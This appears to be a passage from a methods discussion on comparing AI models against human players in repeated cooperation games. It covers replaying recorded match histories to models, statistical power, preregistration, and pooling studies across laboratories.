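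Researchers can also reuse human decisions by showing several models written histories from recorded matches. These histories come from real play, unlike the moves of a scripted partner. The twelve invented matches contain up to 109 different histories, counting the empty one before the first round and nine more from each match.

However, the comparison ends after one move, so it cannot show how people would have responded or what they would have earned. A model may also respond strangely to a history that attributes to it earlier moves it would not have made. Even if the researchers collect many answers, the histories still come from twelve people and may include few examples of the situations that matter most, such as a person who keeps cooperating after several defections.

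Several laboratories can run the same small study and combine the results. Nine studies of twelve people would provide 54 matches per model, enough to detect a 20-point difference with 80% power. The laboratories should preregister the protocol, the main measure and a commitment to include every result. If they pooled only the studies that reached significance on their own, the average difference would be about 50 points when the true difference was 20, and adding more studies would not correct the error.

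Pooling works less well if the difference between the models varies across laboratories. If that difference has a standard deviation of 15 points, the power of the nine combined studies falls from 80% to about 63%. Pooling also requires each laboratory to assign people to both models at random and use the same model versions.
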